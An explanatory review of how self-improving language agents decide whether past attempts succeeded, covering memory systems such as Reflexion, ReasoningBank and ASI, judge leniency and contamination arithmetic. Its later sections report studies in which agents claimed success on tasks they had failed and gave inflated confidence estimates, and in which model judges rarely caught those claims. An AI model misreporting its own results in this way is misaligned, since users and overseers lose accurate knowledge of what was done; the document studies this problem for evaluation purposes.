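# How language agents judge their own task success and what goes wrong when they are mistaken

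## How agents learn from past attempts and where the success label enters

A language agent is a large language model that completes tasks by acting over many steps. It reads a web page, a file or a database, chooses an action such as a click or a tool call, reads the result and chooses again. The model's weights stay the same from one task to the next, so what the agent learns during a task is lost afterwards unless another part of the system stores it. Since about 2023, developers have been adding a memory that holds past attempts, written advice or reusable code, which the agent reads before it starts a new task. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, reviews these designs as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and warns that "one bad write can pollute the store" for many steps afterwards.

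Memory of past attempts can help or hurt an agent. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory raised scores by up to 14.3 percentage points on new tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. In *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 worked through a mixed stream of tasks from six benchmarks and averaged 45.8% without memory, 50.4% with one memory design and 42.4% with another. Whether memory helps may depend partly on whether the attempts stored as successes really succeeded.

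### One task, followed through the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes, size 42, from a web shop. The agent empties the cart, adds the shoes and starts the checkout. The shop returns an error because the account has no payment method. The agent adds the user's card, tries again and reports that it has placed the order. The record of its actions, observations and final report is one episode.

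The episode now needs a success label, a yes or no or a score for whether the agent achieved its task. The label is an estimate of the ground truth, which is what an answer key, a correct check of the shop's records or a careful person would establish. In Fang and colleagues' system, illustrated with a similar shopping task, the label comes from an evaluation report if one exists. Otherwise, a model infers the outcome from the agent's remarks during the episode, such as those where it noticed an error or changed course.

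Other systems pass the record to a judge, a language model that assigns the label. Yan and colleagues provide a judge prompt with three checks. In the shoe example, the judge checks whether the order meets every condition in the request, whether each detail the agent reports appears in something it observed, and whether it bought the exact shoe rather than the one next to it. If the judge is the agent itself or uses the same underlying model, the label is a self-judgment. An external verifier uses evidence beyond a model's opinion, such as a test, the stored order, or a person's review.

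Next, a model reads the episode and writes a lesson, which is advice for later use. The lessons that Fang and colleagues draw from shopping tasks depend on how the attempt went. If the purchase went smoothly, the lesson is to check the cart, address and payment before starting the checkout. If the agent recovered from the payment error and completed the purchase, the lesson is to add a payment method before retrying. If the agent succeeded but removed items from the cart one at a time, the lesson is to empty it with a single command. Some systems instead store a skill, which is a procedure, usually code, that the agent can call again.

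The system then stores the lesson, often after merging it with near-duplicates. When another user asks for a coffee grinder from the same shop, the system compares the request with the descriptions of stored tasks and adds the lessons from the closest matches to the agent's instructions. Fang and colleagues typically add five to ten pieces of advice. The agent's new attempt becomes another episode, and the cycle repeats. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same cycle to web and programming tasks and uses a model to label each attempt as a success or failure.

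### What the label decides

In many designs, the success label determines what kind of lesson the system writes. Yan and colleagues use two prompts. After a positive label, the prompt presents the episode to the writing model as an example of how an agent accomplished the task, and tells it to first work out why the agent succeeded. After a negative label, the model must work out why the attempt failed. Both prompts assume the label is correct. If the agent wrongly ordered size 41 and the judge passed the episode, the writing model has to explain why the purchase was a success, and it will probably come up with reasons.

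*Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) describes a system that similarly analyzes successes and failures in different ways, using scores to separate them. The system makes eight attempts at each task and keeps the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring one. If an attempt reaches the threshold, the system looks for the key point behind its success. If it falls below, the system looks for the earliest step that went wrong. When an error puts a score on the wrong side of the threshold, the system looks for the key to success in a failed attempt or for a misstep in a successful one.

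Relying on a success label for the whole episode is a design choice. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes separate success and failure lessons from the same episode, whatever the overall outcome and without seeing any checker's verdict. This suits episodes like the shoe purchase, which included both a mistake and a good recovery. The method still requires a judgment of which behaviour was effective, but that judgment applies to parts of the episode rather than the whole.

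The label also affects how much weight a lesson carries later. When two pieces of advice conflict, Fang and colleagues favor the one from a successful attempt. The lesson-writing prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) has the same rule. It also says that if every attempt at a task failed, the model may write only a pitfall or a check, not a positive answer. ACE, one of the methods that Yan and colleagues tested, counts how often each piece of advice helped and how often it misled, and the agent is supposed to prefer advice with a good record. These counts also come from a model, which reads the agent's reasoning afterwards.

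Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, argue that a stored label works as a reward even though no training takes place. Their agent, which writes database queries, retrieves past episodes only by similarity, so the label does not affect which episodes it retrieves. But the label appears next to each retrieved episode, so a wrong query with a positive label looks like an example to follow.

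False successes and false failures do different damage. A false success is a failed episode that is labelled a success or that the agent reports as one, and it leads agents to reuse a faulty procedure. A false failure discards a good procedure or, worse, stores a warning against it. The judge prompt from Yan and colleagues includes the rule "A false success is more harmful than a false failure", because memory carries the false success into future behaviour. This is a reasonable working rule, but it is an instruction, not a measured result. In Du's example of harm from the opposite error, an agent that wrongly concludes that an interface always returns errors will stop using it, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct the belief.

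### Success, cause and reuse

A success label indicates whether the agent achieved the task. To learn from the episode, the agent also needs to know which actions caused the outcome and whether the same procedure will work next time. Papers and systems often treat a correct label as if it settled all three questions.

It is hard to tell from the record of an attempt which action caused the outcome. Fang and colleagues point out that an agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision at step 3. Chance adds to the difficulty because it can make a sound choice fail or a poor one succeed. Crediting or blaming the wrong action is called misattribution, and it can happen even when the success label is correct.

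*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether a lesson from a correctly judged failure can mislead an agent. Each of 256 invented scenarios had a recurring job, two interchangeable tools, and a log of at least 180 past runs of each tool. The better tool had worked in 80% to 93% of its runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a scripted run, the agent picked the better tool and hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model, with the full log in view, chose a tool for the next job. Across 11 models, the fresh sessions chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson in memory and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note instead. Most of the effect came from scenarios where the log did not show whether failures were independent of one another, so a recent failure might be a sign of trouble. Still, the log already contained every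 observation in the lesson. The run really had failed, so a more accurate judge would not have changed the result.

Reusing a lesson from a past attempt can fail even when the success label and the identified cause are both right, because the world changes. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, mention the skill that a system distils from one success and replays where it no longer fits. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, tested this with small calendar, task-list and mail services. An agent first completed a task, and a program confirmed the result. Then the service changed without notice. In one case, a calendar field was renamed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent used the old name, the service accepted the call but stored a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the meeting was scheduled.

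Outdated experience did the most harm when the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 is the most urgent. Six models succeeded in 63% of those tasks with no experience, 100% with experience that was still valid, and 23% with experience of a real success that had since become outdated. In 92% of the failed runs with outdated experience, the agent reported the task as done.

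### How a judge's errors accumulate

For the first question, whether the task succeeded, Asadolahi and colleagues use simple arithmetic on two rates to relate the quality of the judge to the quality of the memory. Leniency (ℓ) is the share of failed episodes that the judge labels as successes, and sensitivity (s) is the share of successful episodes that it labels as successes. A perfect judge has ℓ = 0 and s = 1. If ℓ and s are equal, the labels carry no information about which episodes succeeded.

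Let e be the share of attempts that fail. Out of all attempts, a fraction eℓ consists of failures with a success label, and a fraction (1−e)s consists of successes with a success label. Contamination is the share of episodes labelled as successes that in fact failed:

contamination = eℓ / (eℓ + (1−e)s)

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful attempts (s = 0.9) and 40% of failed ones (ℓ = 0.4). If 50 of 100 attempts fail, the judge passes 45 successes and 20 failures, so 20 of the 65 attempts stored in memory as successes (31%) are actually failures. If 70 of the 100 fail, the judge passes 27 successes and 28 failures, and the share of failures among the stored attempts rises to 51% (28 of 55), even though s and ℓ have not changed.

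| Attempts that fail, out of 100 | Labelled as successes | Of these, really failures | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85 | 4 | 5% |
| 30 | 75 | 12 | 16% |
| 50 | 65 | 20 | 31% |
| 70 | 55 | 28 | 51% |
| 90 | 45 | 36 | 80% |

The ratio of false to true successes in memory is e/(1−e) multiplied by ℓ/s. The first factor depends only on how hard the tasks are for the agent, and the second depends only on the judge. With s = 0.9, holding contamination at 10% requires a leniency of 0.10 when half the attempts fail and about 0.04 when 70% fail.

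Task difficulty varies a lot in practice, even for one model. In Yan and colleagues' samples, GPT-5.4 without memory solved 62% of the software repair tasks and 2% of the expert-level academic questions. With the judge in the example, a memory built from the repair tasks would be about 21% contaminated, and one built from the academic questions about 96%. The calculation holds ℓ and s fixed, so it understates contamination on the harder tasks if they are also harder to judge.

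The failure labels behind warnings, by contrast, become more reliable as failures become more common. With 50 failures in 100 attempts, the example judge labels 35 episodes as failures, of which 5 (14%) were really successes. With 70 failures, it mislabels 3 of 45 (7%). On hard tasks, a rule that gives lessons from successes priority over warnings therefore favours the less reliable part of the memory, unless the labels come from a much stricter source. Even when a failure label is correct, the warning can be wrong because the lesson may blame the wrong step.

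Measured values can be worse than those in the example. Asadolahi and colleagues found s = 0.90 and ℓ = 0.76 for their database agent, so it passed about three quarters of its wrong queries when grading its own work. They estimate that the agent would fail 32% of the time if its memory held no errors. With e = 0.32, the formula gives a contamination of 28%, but they observed 42% in the agent's memory. The formula describes only a single pass, so it leaves out any increase in e that stored errors would cause on later attempts.

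### Why benchmarks have ground truth and deployments usually do not

The people who build a benchmark write a check for success along with each task. A factual question comes with its answer, and a programming task comes with tests. For a database question, the benchmark runs the agent's query and a reference query and compares the results. Xu and colleagues could tell that a meeting had no participants because they had built the calendar and could read its stored data.

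A deployed agent gets requests that nobody has solved in advance. The running shoes order has no answer key, and the company that runs the agent may not have access to the shop's order records. The agent sees a confirmation page, but the user may have had conditions that weren't in the request, such as delivery before a race on Sunday. If the size is wrong, the user finds out when the parcel arrives, and by then the system may have stored a lesson from the order and used it on others. Some deployed work does come with a check, such as a repair to software that already has good tests. When there is no check, a model's opinion is an easy substitute.

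Researchers imitate this situation by running agents on benchmarks and withholding the answers. Ouyang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both do this, using the answers only to score the results. A researcher can then compare the agent's labels with the ground truth and calculate ℓ and s. The operator of a deployed agent sees only how many episodes were labeled successes, and different situations can produce the same count. If the judge above labels 65 of 100 attempts successes, half the attempts may have failed, and nearly a third of the stored successes would be wrong. A judge with no leniency could give the same count if about 72 attempts succeeded, and no failures would be stored as successes.

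## How the main systems decide that an attempt succeeded

In most of the systems described here, a language model assigns the success label during the run, and the benchmark's ground truth determines only the published score. A higher score then means that the memory helped on balance, despite any errors in its labels, but it is weak evidence of how many labels were wrong.

### Reflexion and its three evaluators

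*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent that learns by writing lessons to itself. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator, which differs with the kind of task, decides whether it succeeded. After a failure, a model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent tries the same task again with up to three recent reflections in its context. After a success, it stops. If the evaluator wrongly judges an attempt successful, the learning ends too early, but no false lesson enters memory because Reflexion writes lessons only from failures.

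The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulations in which an agent might have to find a mug and examine it under a desk lamp. The simulation signals when a task is complete, so the agent mainly needs to know when to give up and start again. A hand-written rule ends the attempt if the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same response, or takes more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Shinn and colleagues also tried using a language model as the evaluator.

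Reflexion tests question answering on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The evaluator compares the agent's answer with the correct one. On 100 questions, Reflexion raised the accuracy of GPT-4 with Wikipedia search from 39% to 51%. The reflections contributed to this gain, since agents that retried without them solved none of the questions they had first failed. The agent never saw the correct answer, but it was told whether its own answer was right, which a deployed agent would not know. It retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

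For programming tasks, the agent writes its own tests from the description of a function, pairing inputs with expected outputs. The system discards tests that are not valid code, keeps up to six, and runs the agent's solution against them. The agent submits the solution if it passes every test; otherwise, it reflects and rewrites the code. This method falls between self-judgment and external verification because the computer runs the code, but the model generates the expected outputs, which may be wrong.

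Shinn and colleagues compared the results of these tests with the ground truth on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, in Python and in Rust:

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | With Reflexion | Wrong, among solutions that passed the agent's tests | Right, among solutions that failed the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
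| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest) | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

In Python, contamination (the share of wrong solutions among those that passed) was 1.4% on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. GPT-4 alone did about equally well on both benchmarks, so the difference must come mostly from the tests rather than from how often the agent failed. If the rates describe the agent's final submissions, about one in seven of its wrong HumanEval solutions and about half of its wrong MBPP solutions passed its own tests.

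In Python, Reflexion scored 11 points higher than GPT-4 alone on HumanEval but 3 points lower on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues attribute the loss to false passes, in which a wrong solution passes the agent's tests and the agent submits it too early. That can only be part of the explanation, because an agent that submits a wrong first solution does no worse than GPT-4 alone. Unless the lower score was due to chance, the agent must also have replaced correct solutions with wrong ones. It could have done this often, since 59% of the solutions that failed its tests were correct. The false-pass rate on MBPP was 16% in both Python and Rust, yet the score rose in Rust.

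Shinn and colleagues consider false failures less harmful than false successes, because the agent may notice that a test is faulty and keep its code. But it needs some evidence to make that decision. When they removed the tests on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems in Rust and left the agent to reflect on its own, accuracy fell to 52%, below the 60% of GPT-4 alone. This happened because the agent could not tell when its code was already correct and kept making harmful edits.

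### Workflows and written advice

Reflexion uses its lessons to retry the same task. Agents that carry lessons over to new tasks usually learn from successes too, so a failure misjudged as a success can get into their memory. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) stores routines called workflows, such as the steps for finding a place on a map by its name. A model writes each workflow from an attempt and replaces details like the place's name with placeholders. The agent can later build on these workflows. For example, it extended the one for finding a place into one for getting the place's zip code.

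Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) has two modes, which get their success labels from different sources. In offline mode, the system writes workflows from examples prepared in advance, such as human demonstrations. In online mode, it has only the agent's own attempts. After each task, a language model judge from Pan and colleagues (2024) labels the attempt a success or failure. If the judge labels it a success, the system turns the attempt into workflows and adds them to memory before the next task; otherwise, it stores nothing.

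Wang and colleagues tested the online mode on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. Using GPT-4, the agent with AWM completed 35.5% of the tasks, while the best earlier agent without human-written workflows completed 23.5%. WebArena's own programs checked the results, but the agent learned only from the judge's labels, so the gain is evidence about learning without ground truth, unlike Reflexion's gain on HotPotQA.

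Several other systems store advice in plain language. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) describes ExpeL as extracting insights that hold across tasks, and Dynamic Cheatsheet as keeping a running note of strategies that have worked. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) edits its list of advice in small steps to avoid erasing older entries. Because ACE's helpful and misleading counts, described earlier, apply to single pieces of advice, a piece could be counted as helpful in an attempt that failed overall.

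### ReasoningBank's judge

ReasoningBank, Ouyang and colleagues' system for web and programming tasks, also stores advice, but draws it from both successes and failures. The same model attempts each task, labels the attempt a success or failure, and writes the advice, so every label is a self-judgment. When attempting web tasks, the model runs at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. When judging, it runs at 0, so that the same record should get the same label each time. This makes the judge consistent but not more accurate, because a judge that misreads a record will probably repeat the mistake.

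For web tasks, the judge receives the user's request, the record of the attempt, a description of the final page and the agent's reply. Ouyang and colleagues give it different criteria for three types of task:

- When the user wants information, the reply must contain it or state that it is unavailable. The judge must also consider whether the agent did enough to find it. If the user asked for the most-searched items in a shop, for example, the agent should have sorted the items by number of searches.
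- When the user wants to reach a certain page, the judge examines the actions and the final page and ignores the reply.
- When the user wants to change something, such as a setting or the content of a page, the judge again relies on the actions and the final page.

Ignoring the reply is sensible because an agent can report a change that it never made. But the judge may still see the agent's view of events. Web pages are long, so the record contains the agent's reasoning at each step instead of the pages it saw. If the agent misread a page halfway through, the judge reads the mistaken account and can check it only against the final page.

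Depending on the label, the model then gets one of two instructions for writing lessons, much like the pair from Yan and colleagues described earlier. Under both, the model writes up to three items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. The items must not mention particular websites or requests, which makes the advice easier to reuse but removes details that could show a later reader that it came from a mistake.

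ReasoningBank adds new items to memory without pruning, merging or rechecking them. For each new task, it finds the most similar past task and puts the items from that attempt into the agent's instructions. The agent must discuss at each step whether to use them, so it has some chance to reject bad advice. On WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent's success rate fell from 49.7% with items from one past attempt to 44.4% with items from four.

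On WebArena without the map tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8%, and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the agent repairs real software and existing tests check the repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 34.2% to 38.8%. Part of the improvement came from learning from failures. On the shopping tasks, ReasoningBank reached 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both successes and failures. Adding failed attempts to AWM, which has no separate way of handling them, lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%.

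Ouyang and colleagues also checked the judge's labels against the ground truth on the shopping tasks and found that 72.7% were correct. To find out how much the errors mattered, they replaced the judge with simulated judges with fixed accuracies. Performance was best with perfect labels but similar at accuracies between 70% and 90%. They concluded that ReasoningBank is robust to the judge's errors.

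The simulation supports a narrower conclusion because it flips labels at random, so each failed attempt has the same chance of becoming a false success. If half the attempts fail, a simulated judge with 70% accuracy produces a contamination of 30%. A real judge with the same accuracy can make far more errors in one direction than the other. Its errors may also concentrate on one kind of task, so that the agent repeatedly retrieves similar bad advice. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti et al., 2026) reports contamination well above 30% for ReasoningBank on the shopping tasks with newer models.

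A variant of ReasoningBank relies less on whether any single attempt was labeled a success or a failure. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the model compares the attempts to find what the better ones have in common. With five attempts per task, the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena rose from 48.8% to 51.8%. The comparison can reveal an error that only some of the attempts contain, but it is unlikely to reveal one that they all share.

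Philip and colleagues at Meta included ReasoningBank in their October 2026 system, which chooses among five kinds of memory for each task. Their version of ReasoningBank still uses the agent's own model to judge each attempt. The model receives any feedback that appears during the task but not the reward that the benchmark calculates.

### Skill libraries

A stored skill is usually code, so a system can run it before trusting it. *Voyager*, an agent that explores the game Minecraft, does this in each attempt. One model proposes a task, and another writes code to carry it out. In the pseudocode in *Voyager* (2023), the game runs the code and returns any errors along with the agent's new state. A third model, the critic, compares that state with the task, decides whether the attempt succeeded, and writes a critique. If the critic decides that the attempt failed, the code writer tries again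 using the critique, for up to four rounds. If the critic decides that it succeeded, the system stores the code as a skill.

Voyager's critic judges success from evidence in the game rather than from the agent's account of what it did. If the task is to collect an item, the inventory shows whether the agent has it. Other tasks leave less evidence in text. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which adds image input to Voyager, notes that the original agent could not process images, so its critic could not look at a building to check its shape.

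Websites rarely expose their state this completely. In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores a website and collects skills before it works on any user's request. The agent invents its own practice tasks, such as identifying a pill from its color and the letters printed on it, so these tasks have no answer key, even on a benchmark site. A model judges whether an attempt succeeded from the log of the agent's actions and a screenshot of the final page. Its prompt contains no criteria like those in ReasoningBank. The model that writes the skills as code is instructed not to write a function if the task appears to have failed.

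SkillWeaver then tests the new function. If the function needs no input, the system runs it. Otherwise, a model first makes up suitable input, such as the color and imprint of a pill. The test can reveal a button that the code cannot find or a page that does not load. But as *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) points out, passing may show only that the function does not fail immediately. For example, a pill search that ignored the color would still run without an error.

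The published gains were measured against ground truth. The skills raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6% to 29.8%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, where people checked each attempt, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. The weaker GPT-4o mini improved from 9.2% to 14.1% on WebArena using skills that GPT-4o had collected. Other agents can therefore reuse the useful procedures in a library, but they may also reuse any faulty ones that passed the tests.

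### Re-running a skill before storing it

*Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a system with a more demanding test. ASI stores a new skill only after the agent has used it to solve the original task again. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the experiments, serves as agent, judge and skill writer. The judge's prompt is almost identical to ReasoningBank's, except that it includes two instructions to be strict.

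One example is a request to count a shop's reviews that mention the word "satisfied". The agent opens the marketing menu, selects the reviews, searches for the word and tells the user that there are two. After the judge labels the attempt a success, the model turns the steps into two functions, one that opens the reviews and one that searches them. It then rewrites the original attempt to call these functions.

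Simply replaying the rewritten attempt would prove little, because its last step sends the answer "2" whether or not the functions work. ASI therefore deletes all ordinary actions after the last function call. It runs the remaining steps on the website and lets the agent finish the task from there, so the agent has to read the result and answer again. ASI stores the functions only if the new attempt passes three checks:

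1. The judge decides that the attempt solved the task.
2. The attempt used at least one of the new functions.
3. Every call to a new function changed the page.

A program can carry out the second and third checks, but the first again depends on the judge's opinion. If the correct number of reviews is three, because one more appears on a second page of results, the re-run can produce the same wrong answer and get the same wrong label. Suppose the judge has a leniency of 0.4. If its errors on the two attempts were independent, it would pass 16% of failed procedures both times. But the same model applies the same prompt to nearly the same attempt, so the real share is probably much closer to 40%.

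The re-run filtered out many candidates. New skills passed the checks on only 15.6% of the agent's turns, while AWM, which has no such test, added workflows on 31.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 32.7% of WebArena's tasks without memory, 36.3% with AWM and 40.4% with ASI. To separate the effect of testing from that of the code format, Wang and colleagues also turned the tested skills into text and gave them to the agent as advice. With this text, the agent completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 32.6% with untested text. This suggests that testing helped, although the tested text began as code and may also have been better organized.

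A broken skill can also pass the re-run if the agent completes the task without it. Suppose a new function clicks a link and then fails because the next button's identifier changes when the page reloads. The agent can notice the problem and finish the task with ordinary clicks. Because the function changed the page and the task succeeded, the attempt passes all three checks and ASI stores the broken function.

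This happened often when Hajimiri and colleagues ran ASI on the shopping tasks. With GPT-5.4 mini, 72% of the new functions failed at the start of the re-run, and the judge still passed 54% of those re-runs. ASI therefore stored a function that had just failed in about 39% of all re-runs. With the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was about 23%. In these cases the judge may have been right that the agent completed the task, but ASI was wrong to treat a successful attempt as proof that the function worked.

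A function that runs properly may still be of little use on the next task. Hajimiri and colleagues found a function for requesting refunds that always gives the reason "It broke after just three days of use". Re-running the original task cannot reveal the problem if that reason was correct for that task. Testing the function on a different request might reveal it, but someone would then have to decide whether the agent had handled that request correctly.

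Re-running a task also has side effects. Ordering the running shoes again on a live shop would buy a second pair. When Wang and colleagues tried ASI on real websites, they used only requests for information, not actions such as purchases. A deployed agent would need a test copy of the site or a way to undo its actions.

### What the judges see and what the gains mean

AWM, ReasoningBank, SkillWeaver and ASI all learned from a model's labels, and WebArena's own checks produced the scores below.

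| System | What the judge sees | What a success label leads to | WebArena score without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM (online) | The task and the record of the attempt | A workflow in memory | 23.5% → 35.5% (GPT-4) |
| ReasoningBank | The request, actions and reasoning, final page and reply | Up to three strategies in memory (a failure leads to warnings) | 40.5% → 48.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
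| SkillWeaver | The action log and a screenshot of the final page | A function, which the system then tests | 22.6% → 29.8% (GPT-4o) |
| ASI | The request, actions, final page and reply | A function, which the system stores if the re-run passes | 32.7% → 40.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |

The scores cannot be used to rank the systems because the models and sets of tasks differ, and AWM's starting score comes from a separately published agent.

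Hajimiri and colleagues argue that the judges in AWM, ReasoningBank and ASI lack evidence they need. These judges do not see the pages the agent passed through, so they often cannot tell whether it found a piece of information or made it up. For the running shoes, the agent may have noted that it selected size 42, while the final page shows only an order number. A more capable judge would lack the same evidence. Hajimiri and colleagues estimate that showing it every page would take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task on long pages. Self-judgment uses few tokens partly because it leaves out the pages. ReasoningBank's judge uses about 2,200 per task, roughly 4% of the system's total.

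The published gains also depend on what the system is compared with. Memory adds model calls and lengthens the agent's instructions, so Hajimiri and colleagues compared AWM, ASI and ReasoningBank with an agent that had no memory but could take 15 steps per task instead of 10. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent without memory completed 44.8% of the WebArena tasks. The three memory systems completed between 39.3% and 41.0%, and each used more tokens. Wrong labels may not explain the difference, since irrelevant advice and fragile functions can also hold an agent back. Hajimiri and colleagues note that memory may help more when tasks are more alike or depend on information from many earlier tasks.

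## How often agents are wrong about having succeeded

Studies report two percentages that are easy to confuse. Some studies measure leniency, the share of failures that a judge or the agent itself reports as successes. Others measure contamination, the share of reported successes that are failures. The two can differ widely, depending on how often the agent fails.

### What agents claim at the end of a task

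Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' final claims with the real state of the system in two benchmarks. One benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. Advani took 9,876 episodes by agents from eight model families from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The agents failed 1,730 of these episodes.

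Advani sorted these failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases like "successfully" or "you're all set" counted as a claim of success, and phrases like "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, were ambiguous. By this count, 36% of the failures were false successes and 44% were honest failures.

The search is crude, since any message containing "has been" counts as a claim of success. It also flags agents that truthfully report finishing one step of a task they otherwise failed. But a person who read 100 of the supposed false successes agreed with 92 of the labels, so the search patterns probably did not distort the total much. Nobody checked the ambiguous messages, which may contain more false successes.

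False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% (15 of 442) in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state, while in the other two domains only the agent can make changes. Advani suggests that a second party who can check the result may discourage false claims. But only telecom has such a party, so the cause could equally be something else about its tasks, which involve fixing devices and may more naturally end with a transfer to a human.

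The share of failures in which the agent claimed success also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. These figures are all shares of failures, and most episodes succeeded. If every successful episode in the airline and retail tasks also ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the success claims in those tasks were false.

The other benchmark is AppWorld, the set of simulated everyday apps. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani did not have to interpret their wording. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, and Advani left them out. The other two had 1,879 failed episodes with a status, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had written "success".

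Advani excluded from that figure another 1,042 episodes in which the same two designs stopped without writing any status. If all of those failed too, false successes made up 49% of failures, close to the rate in the airline and retail tasks. However, the share of success claims that were false was far higher in AppWorld, at 71% of the 2,014 "success" entries. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, and failed most of the tasks.

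False claims of success remain common in newer agents. In *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents that control robots, Claude Code claimed completion in 82% of its failed episodes and Codex in 71%, though the test covered only 30 tasks. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), which also covers robot tasks, Astra correctly reported 70% of its failures, while two systems using Opus reported 37% and 29%. Each system made 75 attempts. Some of the unreported failures ended without any claim, so not all of them were false claims of success.

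*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports how often agents' claims of completion were false on web tasks with deliberate obstacles, such as a forged confirmation from the server. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task finished in nearly every run, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. These figures would presumably be lower on ordinary tasks.

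One remedy is to have another model read the episode. Advani tested this on about 300 tau2-bench episodes with five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five prompts. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The judges scored between 0.46 and 0.64. Three of them also received the benchmark's task specification, including the list of expected actions, and the best of these scored 0.63.

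A person who reviewed the 10% of episodes that the best judge rated most suspicious would have caught 13% of the false successes, compared with 10% under random selection. Even with a perfect judge, the reviewer would have caught only about 21%, because nearly half of the episodes in the sample were false successes.

Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 for judges on AppWorld, but this is a poor measure of their ability to recognize failure. The score measures how well judges distinguish false successes from honest failures, but they were asked whether the agent had completed the task. The agent failed in both cases, so a judge that correctly rejected every episode would score 0.5.

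Judges can do better when the failure is easy to see. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge saw only the final images that the agent had received, and it recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims of success and 81% of Codex's.

### How confident agents are before, during and after

A claim of success does not show how sure the agent is, so Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their probability of success. Three models each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changing an average of 107 lines across four files in real software. The benchmark's tests showed which changes worked.

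Another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the attempt, it saw the task and the existing code. During the attempt, it saw the record so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished change and could read the code but not run it. In a variant of this last review, the agent was instructed to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table compares the average estimates with the actual success rates.

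| Model | Actual success rate | Before | One quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

After the attempt, the estimates were between 34 and 55 points too high. These are gaps between averages, so they do not show how many episodes would be mislabeled, which depends on the system's threshold. In the ordinary review, 72% of failed attempts received an estimate of at least 70%, so a memory that accepted every attempt at or above that threshold would have a leniency of 0.72. The bug-finding prompt reduced that leniency to 0.45.

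Besides being too high, the estimates barely distinguished good changes from bad ones, so a developer could not correct them just by raising the threshold. The AUROC after the attempt was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. Estimates made before any code existed did slightly better for all three models (0.62, 0.64 and 0.53), although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance.

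Doubt during the attempt was no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell to 17%, below its actual success rate. Between the first and last checkpoints, the estimate fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points). Stopping the agent whenever its confidence fell would have ended many attempts that went on to succeed.

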